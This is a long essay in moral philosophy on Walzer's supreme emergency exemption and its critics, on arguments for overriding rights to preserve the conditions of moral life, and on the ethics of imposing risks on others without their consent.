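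Even in 1940 nobody knew whether bombing cities would work. Walzer describes the choice as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil", and thinks calculating the odds would make no sense. But some rough estimate seems unavoidable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bombing will kill 100,000 civilians, that a Nazi victory would kill fifty million people, and that killing someone counts *m* times as much as failing to save someone. If *m* is 5, the bombing is justified only if it reduces the chance of a Nazi victory by more than one percentage point. If *m* is 100, the reduction must be more than twenty points, and if *m* is 1,000, even certain success would not justify the bombing.

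If the evil were literally immeasurable, even an undetectably small reduction in its probability, such as one in a billion, would justify the raids. Walzer does not accept this. He imagines a case in which failing to bomb would *radically* reduce the chance of defeating Germany. So he needs some standard of likely success, and he cannot derive one from the horror of Nazism.

The political philosopher John Rawls reached almost the same verdict about these dates in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), and wrote that he was following Walzer. But his reasons are narrower. He argues that Nazism threatened civilised life everywhere and that the future of constitutional democracy in Europe was at stake, but he does not mention Britain's own survival. If the Nazis had threatened only one small country and meant to stop there, Walzer would be inclined to let that country bomb German civilians, while Rawls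 apparently would not.

Roberts, in *War and Peace in The Law of Peoples*, finds Rawls's account of force closer to Kant than to Walzer. But Rawls permits some deliberate killing of innocent people, and *The Incompatibility of Rawls's Justice as Fairness and His Just War Approach* (2024) argues that this treats them merely as means and so conflicts with his own Kantian theory of justice. Eberle, in *Irreconcilable Disagreement* (2021), explains that Rawls held that a statesman's duties conflict with the older Catholic doctrine of double effect, which forbids intending the death of the innocent even in a supreme emergency.

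### Whether Britain had a choice

In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Bellamy argues that civilians should keep their immunity even in a supreme emergency and that Walzer's example rests on a false choice. British air force leaders had favoured attacks on civilian morale for more than twenty years before 1940. In 1918 Frederick Sykes, the chief of the air staff, advocated the "wholesale bombing" of crowded industrial centres. His successor, Hugh Trenchard, said that the army's policy was to defeat the enemy army and the air force's was to defeat the enemy nation.

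Another officer, John Slessor, argued in the early 1930s that aircraft would do more good by attacking supply lines, communications and headquarters. Bellamy argues that ministers would have had better options in 1940 if Slessor's views had prevailed. Bombing cities doesn't seem to have crippled German industry, since industrial output was more than three times as high in July 1944 as in February 1942.

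Bellamy's history is a good reason to doubt premise 3. But a minister in 1940 had to use the bombers and crews Britain already had, and output in 1944 does not show what anyone could reasonably have expected four years earlier. More importantly, Walzer's argument is conditional. If Britain had a better option, it was not in a supreme emergency as he defines one, and his principle could still be right about a country that had no better option.

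Bellamy replies that armies which refuse to attack civilians always develop alternatives, often better ones. This is plausible as advice to governments in peacetime, but it seems too convenient as a claim about every possible war, because nothing guarantees that the permissible strategy will work.

He also complains that Walzer makes a fundamental right conditional, as a utilitarian would. Primoratz answers that a view can take consequences into account without being utilitarian, since utilitarianism considers only consequences. A threshold deontologist would agree. Bellamy also worries that Serbian leaders could have used the argument in Bosnia and Kosovo, since they might have believed that defeat would bring massacre and expulsion. But Walzer requires the danger to be real, so their belief alone would not have been enough.

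The immunity that Bellamy defends protects civilians less than it may seem to, because in a supreme emergency he would let leaders take greater risks with enemy civilians, provided that any deaths are a side effect of attacks on military targets. *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) argues that if supreme emergencies exist, every situation in which a state may justifiably wage war is one. If so, foreseeably killing civilians while bombing a railway yard also needs an extraordinary justification, and differs less from killing the people of a bombed city.

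### Who else may claim the exemption

A man under fire may not use a stranger as a shield, and Walzer agrees that individuals may defend themselves only against their attackers. In *Just war and the supreme emergency exemption*, Toner (2005) argues that if a state may kill innocent people to save itself, so may an individual. He expects many people to find this implication unacceptable, but doesn't claim that it refutes every version of the exemption.

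Primoratz has the best reply, which is that mass murder is much worse than a single murder, and that a people also gives its members the language, memory and institutions within which they live their lives. A single victim's death does not destroy all this for everyone else. But if the community makes the difference, an isolated people with only two hundred members may kill innocent people to survive, while two hundred airline passengers from all over the world may not. Anyone who finds that hard to accept probably has reason to take Toner's objection seriously.

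The philosopher C. A. J. Coady asks why only states should be able to claim the supreme emergency exemption, since an insurgent group may also represent a political community in mortal danger. Walzer had argued that terrorism by such groups is unnecessary in a democracy and useless against a totalitarian state, yet he defended the early British raids on German cities, which were terrorism against a totalitarian state. Coady adds that a huge corporation on which many livelihoods depend might claim the exemption next. Each extension makes it less plausible that only the rarest circumstances can justify such killing, and he concludes that nobody should have the exemption.

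Primoratz agrees with Coady about stateless peoples but not about corporations, whose employees can survive a bankruptcy. Walzer later conceded part of the point, allowing that a stateless group might justifiably use terrorism against a threat of genocide, though he thought no recent terrorists had faced one. His concession seems right, because a people facing extermination has the same interest in surviving whether or not it has a state.

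*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises the possibility that an enemy might invoke the exemption too. The exemption could be restricted to countries with a just cause, which is how Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, describes Walzer's doctrine. But a country might start an unjust war, lose, and then face the massacre of its entire population. Its children did nothing to start the war, so premise 4 applies to them as much as to anyone. Its government created the emergency, which may count against its leaders but hardly makes the children's deaths less terrible.

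Sorell (2013) discusses minorities in *Walzer on Community and Emergency*. Suppose a state bans a tenth of its people from its universities and punishes them for teaching their own language. When its leaders say they must save a common way of life, these people may answer that they have never been allowed to share it. They still have every reason to want the enemy stopped if it means to kill everyone, but if it means only to replace the country's institutions, they might be better off under the new ones.

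Walzer can reply that a political community is not the same as a state, and that one state may contain several communities. That answers the charge that he ignores minorities, but it also means that a state's leaders can no longer claim to act for everyone in the country. A minority they threaten with extermination could even invoke the supreme emergency exemption against them.

### Communities and the people in them

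Critics often accuse Walzer of caring more about communities than about people. Reiner (2015) thinks they have misread him, as he argues in *'Supreme Emergencies', Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*. On Reiner's interpretation, belonging to a community helps make people who they are, and Walzer values the community only because it matters so much to its members. Lund defends the supreme emergency doctrine as tightly limited and consistent with the rest of Walzer's work, including his belief that there is more than one source of moral value.

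Lund's defence refutes the charge of inconsistency but doesn't show that the view is right. Reiner's is more helpful because it explains who loses when a community disappears. The survivors of a massacre lose their relatives and also the people with whom they shared a language and a past. But if a community matters only through its members, one with fifty million members would seem to matter more than one with fifty thousand. Walzer denies that large nations have greater rights, so he has to explain why the number of members doesn't matter.

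The philosopher Daniel Statman raises this difficulty. Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, illustrates it with a small, decent community that can escape extermination only by using weapons of mass destruction against a large aggressor. Using them would kill more innocent people than it would save. Ordinary lesser-evil reasoning forbids this, but Walzer's exemption, as most people understand it, permits it.

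Statman tries treating the case as self-defence, since one victim may kill ten culpable attackers if he has to. He concludes that this also fails, because a German child or street cleaner is not responsible for the threat. So he thinks the exemption has no sound basis.

Benbaji tries to rescue the supreme emergency argument by claiming that some murders are worse than ordinary ones, namely those committed by killers who believe that their victims have no moral worth and that killing them improves the world. On his view, a statesman who prevents such murders may be preventing the greater evil even if he kills more people than he saves.

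Genocide involves a special kind of contempt, but a child who dies under British bombs loses as much as a child whom the Nazis murder, and it is hard to tell her parents that she had to die partly because of what other killers believed about other victims. If contempt counts at all, it surely cannot outweigh a large difference in the number of deaths. The exemption is therefore most defensible where an ordinary lesser-evil comparison also supports it, which is far from true in the small community's case.

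### The moral disaster test

Primoratz thinks Walzer describes the danger too loosely. At different points Walzer speaks of a threat to morality itself, an age of barbarism across Europe, the extermination or enslavement of one people, and a threat to a community's "survival and freedom". A state that loses only its independence might claim to fit the last description. Another critic, Stephen Nathanson, points out that many Americans would have called the period after the attacks of 11 September 2001 a supreme emergency, although the United States did not come close to destruction.

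Primoratz accepts only two threats as moral disasters: the extermination of an entire people and its violent expulsion from its land. He leaves out enslavement because enslaved people, unlike the dead, can still hope for freedom. He also rejects the idea of a threat to morality itself, because prisoners and guards went on making moral judgments even in Nazi and Soviet camps.

Primoratz adds a third condition to Walzer's two. Leaders must have very strong reasons to believe that attacking civilians will work and that nothing else will. If they only hope it will work, they must not attack, because they would be gambling with innocent people's lives. He regards the British bombing as an atrocity that no such argument can justify.

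Some people fear that any exception will lead to others. He replies that this is a poor reason to give a people facing extermination, because it would require their leaders to let them all die so that others might be less tempted to break a rule.

The requirement of strong evidence is a clear improvement on the wager. His treatment of expulsion is less convincing. An expelled people is still alive and may hope to go home, just as an enslaved people may hope for freedom, so it is unclear why his list includes expulsion but not enslavement. If he excludes enslavement because it can end, a consistent test would cover only extermination.

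### Justified, excused or still wrong

Brian Orend, who has written a book about Walzer's ethics of war, thinks that a country in a supreme emergency has no morally right option. On his view, it kills out of something like animal terror, and others may excuse it because it acts under duress. Primoratz objects that governments do not work like this. British leaders discussed the bombing in committees over many months, and they would have excluded a colleague who was terrified. Walzer would also reject the idea that morality does not apply in such cases, since, as Calder notes in *Walzer and War*, he insisted that moral rules govern every moment of human history.

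Parkin (2014), in *Pacifism, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Tragedy*, offers an excuse that doesn't depend on panic. He is a pacifist who believes that modern war kills too many innocent people to be justifiable. Suppose a leader can stop the killing of a million innocent people only by killing 100,000 others. Parkin thinks both courses may be wrong, even if one is less bad than the other. Since the leader must then choose between two wrongs, others may excuse her for whichever she chooses, provided she did not create the situation herself.

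Statman answers that an act can be bad in itself and still be justified as the lesser evil, and that a leader who chooses the greater evil is to blame. This seems right. If a leader cannot avoid doing wrong, that may excuse her for doing some wrong, but not for choosing the worse one. Parkin himself says that she should try to minimise the harm. Once he allows that she ought to choose one course over the other, she has most of what people usually mean by a justification. He adds a reminder that the 100,000 victims still have a complaint.

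Walzer tries to preserve that complaint while still telling the leader to act. In a 1973 essay he argued that politicians sometimes have to get "dirty hands", meaning they do what they ought to do and are guilty of a wrong in doing it. He thought nobody would want to live under a ruler who cared more for his own innocence than for his people's safety. In a passage on supreme emergencies that Benbaji quotes, Walzer writes that the victims' rights are "still standing at the very moment they are overridden".

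Walzer found a sign of this guilt in Britain's refusal to honour Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, after the war. The example is awkward because Harris took command in early 1942, only months before Walzer thinks the emergency ended. By Walzer's own account, then, most of what Harris did was simply wrong, rather than a rightful act that left him guilty.

Primoratz shows how an act can be both right and wrong without contradiction. When two duties conflict and one is weightier, the agent ought to fulfil that one, but still has reason to regret breaking the other. Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it explains the case of Feinberg's backpacker in a similar way. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, also treats supreme emergency as one example of a justified rights violation, which needs no special rules. It matters less whether a leader who commits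 such a violation should feel *guilt*, as Walzer believes, or only a terrible kind of regret. In either case, the victims' families have a strong claim to an apology and to whatever amends are still possible.

Walzer was not entirely consistent. Benbaji also quotes a later remark in which Walzer says that terrorism may in rare cases be excused, though not justified. But his argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* is about what leaders should decide, and they don't need an excuse in advance for doing what they ought to do. If its premises are true, the argument gives them a lesser-evil justification. It is strongest when a people faces extermination, there is good evidence that the attack will work and nothing else will, and the attack will kill far fewer people than it saves. The British raids probably lacked such evidence, but some of the ministers who approved the early ones may still have an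 excuse if they had honestly and carefully judged that Britain had no other chance.

The argument does much less to justify a state's saving itself by endangering everyone else. If the survival of political communities is so valuable, enemy and neutral communities count too, and a state cannot appeal to that value while destroying two other peoples to save its own. Walzer also considers the destruction of humanity a greater loss than the destruction of any nation. A state might answer that it exposes the others to only a small chance of destruction, an argument Walzer had to consider when he wrote about nuclear deterrence.

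## Preserving the conditions of moral life

Walzer would let leaders kill to save a community because he values the community so highly. Some people who plead necessity make the stronger claim that they are protecting the possibility of morality itself, without which nobody would have any duties. If that is true, they need not weigh one group's deaths against another's, because no single duty could outrank what all duties depend on.

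Toner describes a principle of this kind, under which leaders may suspend a moral rule if keeping it would tend to destroy the institution of morality. He thinks this is probably what Walzer had in mind. The argument has three premises:

1. People can have moral duties, or live by them, only while a certain condition holds.
2. The condition will soon fail unless someone does what morality ordinarily forbids.
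3. No duty can outweigh the condition on which every duty depends.

Conclusion: that person may do whatever will preserve the condition.

Philosophers have proposed at least four candidates for the condition of moral life: security, a public legal order, whatever people need in order to act, and the existence of human beings.

### Security and law

Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known version in *Leviathan* (1651). He listed "laws of nature", such as seeking peace, keeping agreements and showing gratitude. These laws always oblige people to *want* everyone to follow them, but oblige people to act on them only when it is safe enough. Someone who kept his promises where nobody else did would make himself prey to others. Suppose two neighbours agree to throw away their weapons, with no government to enforce the agreement. On Hobbes's view, neither has to go first if he has good reason to suspect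 that the other will cheat, and each may do whatever he judges necessary to stay alive.

This permission is limited. Everybody has it, so people who are endangered by someone else have an equal right to fight back. Hobbes also held that a person must seek peace as long as he has any hope of it. In a note to *De Cive*, an earlier book, he added that some laws of nature bind even in war. Cruelty remains wrong, for example, because revenge that serves no future good does not help anyone stay alive.

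Hobbes compared rulers to gladiators who keep their weapons pointed at each other. But he noted that their subjects can still work and trade behind frontier forts, and so escape the misery of people without a government. On his account, therefore, mutual fear between states is not the collapse that releases people from their duties.

Kant thought duties hold with or without security. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, where he also denied any right of necessity, he argued that people's rights are insecure without a state. Two farmers may both honestly claim the same meadow. Without a judge, each will act on his own opinion, so whatever right either has is only provisional. Everyone therefore has a duty to enter a public legal order, and may compel his neighbours to do the same.

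Someone who pleads necessity might add that a person who lets this legal order collapse endangers everybody's rights at once. Kant came close to saying so in a 1793 essay on theory and practice. He thought that a son who could save the state from disaster only by betraying his father should do it, because the duty to avert the state's ruin is unconditional, while the duty to spare his father holds only if the father has committed no crime against the state. The example therefore doesn't support sacrificing an innocent person. If the legal order collapses anyway, Kant holds that citizens have a duty to build another one and are not free to act as they please.

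### What every agent needs

In *Complex Technology, Complex Calculations*, the legal scholars Beyleveld and Brownsword (2009) defend the Principle of Generic Consistency, which they take from the philosopher Alan Gewirth. It requires every agent to respect the "generic rights" of all agents. These are rights to whatever people need to pursue any purpose at all, or to have a general chance of success. Life is an obvious example, since a person must be alive to pursue any purpose.

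Gewirth argues that an agent with any purpose must think he ought to defend the general conditions he needs to pursue it. He must therefore claim a right to those conditions. His only ground for claiming this right is that he is an agent, so he must grant it to every other agent. If he refuses, he contradicts his own understanding of himself as an agent.

Many philosophers reject the second stage, because needing something, however badly, does not obviously give anyone a right to it. Even if the argument works, it gives little support to a government that wants to sacrifice some agents for others. Beyleveld and Pattinson, who apply the principle to disputes about the Covid-19 pandemic, hold that generic rights are inalienable and include claims to help as well as to non-interference. A government may fail people it could have protected if it lets an epidemic spread, but it also violates villagers'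 rights if it deliberately infects them to study the disease. Since the agents on both sides have rights, the principle gives no general permission to ignore those of either group.

In an editorial in *Law, Innovation and Technology*, Brownsword and Somsen use the term "global commons" for the essential infrastructure for human social existence. They discuss the view that Covid-19 was only one acute threat to this infrastructure, and that modern ways of living threaten it continually. This makes the condition easier to picture, but also much broader. Clean water is plainly part of the infrastructure, but it would be absurd to suspend morality during every water shortage.

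### Jonas and the wager

The philosopher Hans Jonas wanted to protect the existence of humanity. Jonas (1973) writes in *Technology and Responsibility* that earlier moralists assumed the human condition was "given once for all". They needed no rule against ending the species because people had no means of doing so.

Jonas proposed such a rule in a book he published in German in 1979. Gabriel's (2018) *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*, a set of extracts compiled for students in Vienna, contains four versions of it. One requires people to act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on earth. A simpler one forbids them to endanger the conditions for humanity's indefinite survival.

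An essay in Philosophy World Democracy defends this rule by arguing that anyone who has responsibilities must also make it possible for others to have them in future, so that responsibility does not disappear from the world. The argument is attractive, but a critic may answer that if nobody existed, nobody would be failing to meet a responsibility. Jonas therefore also needs to show that a world with responsible beings is better than one without them.

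Jonas tried to show this from the nature of life. He argued that living things have purposes, and that a world with purposes is better than one without them. Human beings are the most developed product of life and the only ones who can knowingly protect it, so they have a duty to do so. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, objects that this reasoning assumes values from the start, which risks making it circular, and that it depends on a rational metaphysics Jonas never managed to establish. But people can accept the rule without the metaphysics, because the deaths of eight billion people would be reason enough to avoid extinction even for someone who doubts that nature has purposes.

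In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas discussed "the element of wager in human action". Anyone who acts gambles to some extent with other people's interests, as a driver taking a sick child to hospital gambles with the safety of pedestrians. Jonas asked when someone may stake *everything* that other people have. According to a passage that Gabriel reprints, this can be justified only to avert the greatest evil, never to bring about the greatest good. The gamble must also be in the interest of the people it puts at risk.

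Suppose a starving town's council can plant an untested crop that will either feed everyone or ruin the fields for good. Jonas's distinction between avoiding the greatest evil and pursuing the greatest good could permit the council to plant it. A prosperous town that plants the same crop to get larger harvests has no such defence, even if the odds are identical, because Jonas holds that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He concluded that the great ventures of technology lack this defence too, because people undertake them to improve on what they already have and, at their most ambitious, to create a paradise on earth.

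The distinction is useful but easy to evade, because almost any improvement removes some evil. The prosperous town might describe the larger harvest as a way to save children who would otherwise die of diseases that richer towns can treat. Jonas can reply that he meant the *greatest* evil, and that ordinary illness and poverty, though terrible, do not leave a whole people with nothing to lose. A council would still have to decide when things were bad enough, and the people who wanted to plant would probably think they already were.

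Jonas's requirement that the gamble serve the people at risk is more restrictive. A statesman may lead his nation into a war that could destroy it if the alternative is worse for that nation. The same reasoning does not allow him to stake a neutral country that would otherwise have been safe. Jonas also set a limit that applies even in an emergency. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his rule that nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole."

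### Emergencies without an enemy

Epidemics and asteroids could destroy security, law and human life as thoroughly as any army. The philosopher Per Sandin asks whether the idea of a supreme emergency also covers such threats, even though no hostile group is behind them. Writers on the subject have usually assumed that a hostile group threatens a community, which then attacks members of that group.

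In his example, a group of poor farmers live so close to their pigs and ducks that new flu viruses keep emerging. There is compelling evidence that an unusually contagious and deadly one is on its way. The farmers do not know this, and there is no time to explain it to them. If nobody intervenes, the pandemic will kill large numbers of people and nearly wipe out one community. That community can prevent this only by doing something to the farmers that it would normally have no right to do, such as isolating them or forcing them to take drugs with gruesome and sometimes lethal side effects.

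Sandin thinks a version of Walzer's doctrine applies here, since a virus can end a community's way of life just as an invader can. But he very much doubts that the doctrine is defensible, because communities come and go without morality disappearing. He also imagines a small community that can save itself only by a measure that kills everyone above a certain age, in its own country and in others. The measure kills far more people than the community has members, but the victims are so scattered that no other community dies out. Walzer's doctrine seems to permit this, just as it seemed to permit Benbaji's small community to use weapons of mass destruction.

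Sandin also considers Orend's rules of prudence for a country that, in Orend's view, has no right option left. The country should use extreme measures only as a last resort, announce them publicly, appeal to other countries for help, aim only at survival, and act only with a reasonable probability of success. Sandin argues that most of these are moral rules that Orend lets in "through the back door". Announcing the plan could be imprudent, since the farmers might flee and spread the virus. And a community that cared only about surviving would try a drug with a tiny chance of working, since that is better than no chance. The reason not to expose the farmers to grave danger for so little is moral. Sandin concludes that people should be extremely wary of pleading supreme emergency, especially when there is no enemy.

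The community could share his wariness and still act. Paying the farmers well to stay in their villages for a month, and making them stay if they refuse, would be a small harm compared with a deadly pandemic. An ordinary lesser-evil comparison can justify that without appeal to a supreme emergency.

### From a condition to a permission

Even if morality depends on some condition, premise 3 does not follow. A court cannot work without money, but a judge may not sell a verdict to pay the clerks. Likewise, people must be alive to have duties, but that does not mean every duty gives way when lives are at stake. Someone who pleads necessity has to explain how much the condition matters and why it matters more than the rights he would infringe. That is a lesser-evil comparison, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

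The Hobbesian version also has a problem with timing. While people are secure, their duties bind them, including any duty not to endanger their neighbours. Those duties lapse only once security has collapsed, when there is none left to preserve. A Hobbesian can fairly reply that being secure today includes having good reason to expect safety next month, but he then needs solid evidence that collapse is coming, not just a ruler's anxiety.

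It also matters whether everyone needs the condition or only one community does. People everywhere need security and law, but they do not need one particular government to provide them. Hobbes accepted this, holding that subjects owe obedience to a ruler only while the ruler can protect them, and that they may submit to a conqueror once that protection fails. He would therefore often advise surrender, even though he is the philosopher defenders of extreme measures might most naturally quote. His advice would change if the conqueror meant to kill everyone, since there would then be no protection to accept. But even extermination, about as great an evil as one people can suffer, leaves moral life intact elsewhere.

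Many defeats would destroy a favoured form of moral life but leave moral life itself intact. Walzer wrote that a threatened community faces "moral as well as physical extinction" and the end of its way of life. But after the Roman Republic ended, Romans went on making promises, raising children and criticising their rulers. They did lose political freedom, and people may have good reason to fight and die to prevent such a loss. But people cannot defend endangering everyone else by saying that morality would otherwise disappear.

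Jonas's wording can lead to the same mistake. He wanted to protect *genuine* human life, and humanity's essence as well as its existence. A government could claim that life under a foreign tyranny is not genuinely human, and that it may therefore risk human extinction to prevent that tyranny. Jonas would not have allowed this, since he forbade gambling with either humanity's existence or its essence. But his rule is little help to someone who sincerely believes that one course endangers humanity's existence and the other its essence. It seems more sensible to put existence first, because people under a tyranny, or their grandchildren, may one day be free of it.

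### Whether the means destroy the end

People who abandon moral limits to save morality may destroy it. Kant made this point about war, arguing that a state defending itself may not use its subjects as spies, assassins or poisoners, because doing such things would make them unfit to be citizens. He also said that if justice perishes, it is no longer worthwhile for human beings to live on the earth. He thought a court would reject with contempt a proposal from doctors to spare a condemned man if he submitted to dangerous experiments and survived them, even though the doctors might learn something useful to everyone.

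Part of the objection is that an official who has learned to lie, torture or kill in an emergency may continue when it is over, and that the institutions that protected people's rights may not recover. Britain's conduct in the Second World War partly supports this, since on Walzer's dating it went on bombing German civilians for years after the emergency had passed. But British courts and elections survived the war, so even very serious wrongs need not destroy a country's moral life.

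The objection is more persuasive against measures that permanently change how people live. Brownsword and Somsen describe governments that stop telling people what they ought to do and instead use technology to make disobedience impossible. During an epidemic, for example, a government might fit every front door with a lock that it controls. Residents would probably be safer from infection, but they would no longer be choosing to stay at home for their neighbours' sake. If the locks were permanent, the government would have preserved people's lives while taking away much of their agency. Brownsword and Somsen ask whether technology can solve global problems without irreversibly eroding human agency, which is a serious test for anyone who defends a measure as preserving the conditions of agency.

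The objection shows that "anything may be done" cannot be right, because some things a government might do would end the moral life it says it is protecting. The clearest example is an act that might kill everyone. But breaking a moral rule does not always defeat its own purpose in this way, since a father who steals bread for his starving children does not destroy honesty.

### Turning the argument round

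The appeal to moral life can be turned against the person who makes it:

1. The continued existence of moral life is of paramount value, so no lesser interest may outweigh it.
2. The proposed act might end moral life for everyone.
3. Holding back carries no such risk, although it may lead to some other grave evil.

Conclusion: the value that the agent invokes condemns the act.

This can be called the symmetry argument, since it applies the same standard to the danger the agent creates as to the one he fears. Beyleveld and Brownsword defend a similar principle about precaution, which they derive from Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelievers lose everything if they are wrong, while believers lose nothing. Beyleveld and Brownsword reject his argument, partly because some other god might exist who damns people for believing in the biblical one. But they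 think the same form of reasoning works when people already know what they must avoid.

Albert cannot be certain that Betty, who behaves just as he does, really has a mind. He would lose little by mistakenly treating her as an agent, but mistakenly treating her as an object would be categorically forbidden, meaning that no purpose of his could excuse it. He must therefore treat her as an agent. The general conclusion drawn from this case is that nobody may risk doing something categorically forbidden if they can refrain without running another risk of that kind. This holds even when they cannot know whether the risk is real.

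The principle can have drastic results. Beyleveld and Brownsword point out that if executing an innocent person is categorically forbidden, courts should never impose the death penalty, because guilt usually depends on intentions and nobody can be absolutely certain of another person's. Applied to human extinction, the principle would rule out any act that could conceivably kill everyone, and someone could imagine almost any new chemical doing so.

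They also state a more moderate principle, which suits the symmetry argument better. The worse the feared result of an act is compared with the result of refraining, the less suspicion is needed to forbid it. Courts acquit a defendant whose guilt is open to reasonable doubt because convicting the innocent is worse than freeing the guilty, but they do not demand absolute certainty. By the same reasoning, modest evidence should be enough to forbid an act that might end all moral life, though idle speculation should not.

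A government might give up premise 1 and say that moral life is very valuable but not paramount. It would then avoid the symmetry argument, but it would also lose its reason for claiming that preserving moral life overrides every duty. It would need an ordinary lesser-evil justification, and would have to count the rights of everyone it endangered. It also could not call only *its own* community's moral life paramount, since other communities could say the same of theirs.

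It might also argue that the chance of catastrophe is very small. That is relevant, but the evil it fears is uncertain too, so it must discount both.

### When holding back may be as dangerous

A better reply is to deny premise 3. Suppose an approaching asteroid may kill everyone on earth. Scientists can try to deflect it, but they may mistakenly send it into the earth when it would otherwise have missed. Humanity may die out whether or not they try. A rule against ever staking humanity's existence, or against anything that might cause extinction, therefore rules out both options. The symmetry argument then gives no reason to prefer holding back.

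Jonas also advised people to listen more to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of salvation. This helps when one adviser predicts disaster and another predicts prosperity, but it does not help the scientists, because they hear a prophecy of doom about each course.

In a later article, *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, Beyleveld and Brownsword discuss regulators who know only that an activity might cause some harm, with a probability anywhere between zero and one. They argue that such regulators act rationally if they prevent the harm whenever it would be worse than losing the activity's benefits. But if both the harm and the loss of the benefits could mean extinction, neither outcome is worse than the other, and someone has to find out more about how probable each is.

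So it matters whether the two dangers are of the same kind. The scientists are trying to save everyone from the asteroid. Most governments that plead necessity fear a lesser danger, such as losing a war or living under a rival's domination. If they risk human extinction to prevent that, premise 3 is true and the symmetry argument applies to them.

When acting and not acting both carry a real risk of extinction, the paramount value of moral life favours whichever course has the lower total risk, once people have looked for safer alternatives. An agent who wants to act must give evidence that acting is the lower-risk course. Describing how terrible extinction would be doesn't show this, because the extinction the agent might cause would be equally terrible.

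If the evidence suggests that acting and not acting are about equally risky, the value of moral life does not decide between them, and people's ordinary rights become important again. Those who would suffer from the act can object that the agent is endangering them without their consent. He cannot answer that he is making them safer, because he has no good evidence that he is. If the danger is developing slowly enough, he also has a practical reason to wait, because he may learn more and can still act later, whereas he cannot undo a catastrophe he has caused.

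## When what is imposed is a risk rather than a harm

Someone accused of endangering people without their consent can reply that everybody does it. A woman who drives to the shops slightly endangers every pedestrian she passes, without asking them. A rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid her to drive. But if she may drive, a government might argue that it may impose a small risk of catastrophe, since it has a much better reason than she does.

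### Two rules that fail

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to infringe someone's right before taking the risk counts as infringing it. If any chance is enough, almost every action is forbidden. The alternative is to set a threshold, but Nozick could not see how a theory of natural rights could do so on principle.

Steigleder (2012) points out in *Risk and Rights* that a complete ban would also wrong the people it restrained. The driver has rights too, and a ban would certainly restrict her freedom in order to spare the pedestrians an injury that will probably never happen.

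One alternative is to allow an activity whenever its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety introduced the practice of measuring risk as expected harm, which is now standard in many fields. Driving easily passes this test because roads carry food and ambulances as well as shoppers.

But this rule seems to permit too much. Suppose a factory could make enough extra medicine to save two patients a year by venting a gas that gives each of the hundred people in the next village a 1% chance of dying that year. The village can expect one death a year, so adding up expected deaths favours venting the gas, even if nobody there needs the medicine. The multiplier used for weighing lesser evils would require the factory to save more than two patients, but it still would not account for the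 same hundred people bearing the risk every year for benefits that always go to someone else.

Adding up also requires probabilities that people seldom have. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say he knew it was unloaded, but if someone then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could reasonably refuse because he might have made a mistake. When a life depends on the answer, people should consider the small doubts they ignore when little is at stake.

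### Whether a risk wrongs anyone if nothing happens

*"But You Could Have Hurt Me!"* (Bowen 2022) describes a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. No bullet fires, and she never does it again. If the housemate finds out, she may be frightened and buy a lock for her door. But almost everyone thinks pulling the trigger mattered morally even if the housemate never finds out.

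Bowen concludes that risks are harmful either never or only in a few cases. On the standard account that Bowen uses, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and the housemate seems no worse off in the morning. Someone could answer that she wanted not to be at risk, and that frustrating this desire made her life go worse, but Bowen rejects this answer. If Bowen is right, something other than harm must explain why imposing the risk was wrong, and we can't simply apply existing theories of when people may harm each other.

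The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people matters morally because it reduces their autonomy. He compares risks to hidden traps near a walker, which leave her fewer safe ways to go even if she never steps on one and doesn't know they are there. On this view, imposing a risk takes away some of a person's acceptable options whether or not it injures her.

Steigleder has two objections to the explanation from autonomy, which Bowen also rejects. First, suppose that a toxin in the air sickens only workers with a certain constitution. The others could breathe it safely, so it is unclear which safe option they have lost. Second, roadworkers who dig holes in a pavement, fence them off and mark a way round also reduce people's options, but nobody has a right against that. The second objection seems especially strong, since a trap is surely objectionable because someone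 may get hurt in it.

Steigleder's own, simpler answer is that if people have a right not to be killed, they also have a right that others not endanger their lives without a sufficient reason. Whether an act endangers them depends on what a reasonable person would have thought at the time. He imagines a man who picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at his companion and pulls the trigger. The pistol turns out to be empty, so in one sense there was never any danger, but he still should not have done it. By the same reasoning, a state that risks other people's lives cannot justify doing so by pointing out that they survived.

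### Rights and fair exchange

Steigleder divides risks into two groups. He thinks people may generally impose those in one group, which he calls F-risks, or risks to freedom, because a ban would restrict people too much. For example, someone may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she is careful and can afford to replace it, but not if it is an irreplaceable first edition. More controversially, he counts the risk that a driver will kill a pedestrian as an F-risk, provided that the driver obeys traffic rules and keeps the danger under control.

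All other risks are W-risks, or risks to well-being, and imposing them requires a special justification. The people at risk may have agreed to it. The agent may be protecting a more important right than the one he endangers, as when he risks someone's property to save a life. Or the risk may come from a social practice that protects people better than any available alternative. Courts, for example, sometimes convict innocent people, but people's rights would be less secure without criminal law.

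He thinks that even a parent rushing a badly injured child to hospital may exceed the speed limit only as far as the parent can control the extra danger. He leaves open whether a very good chance of saving many people could justify a smaller, uncontrolled risk to others, but he would limit any such permission to particular emergencies.

The argument relies heavily, perhaps too heavily, on the idea of control. Each careful driver can be fairly sure of not killing anyone, but in a country with millions of careful drivers, some will kill someone. More plausibly, this risk is acceptable because nearly everyone, including most pedestrians, gains something from the roads.

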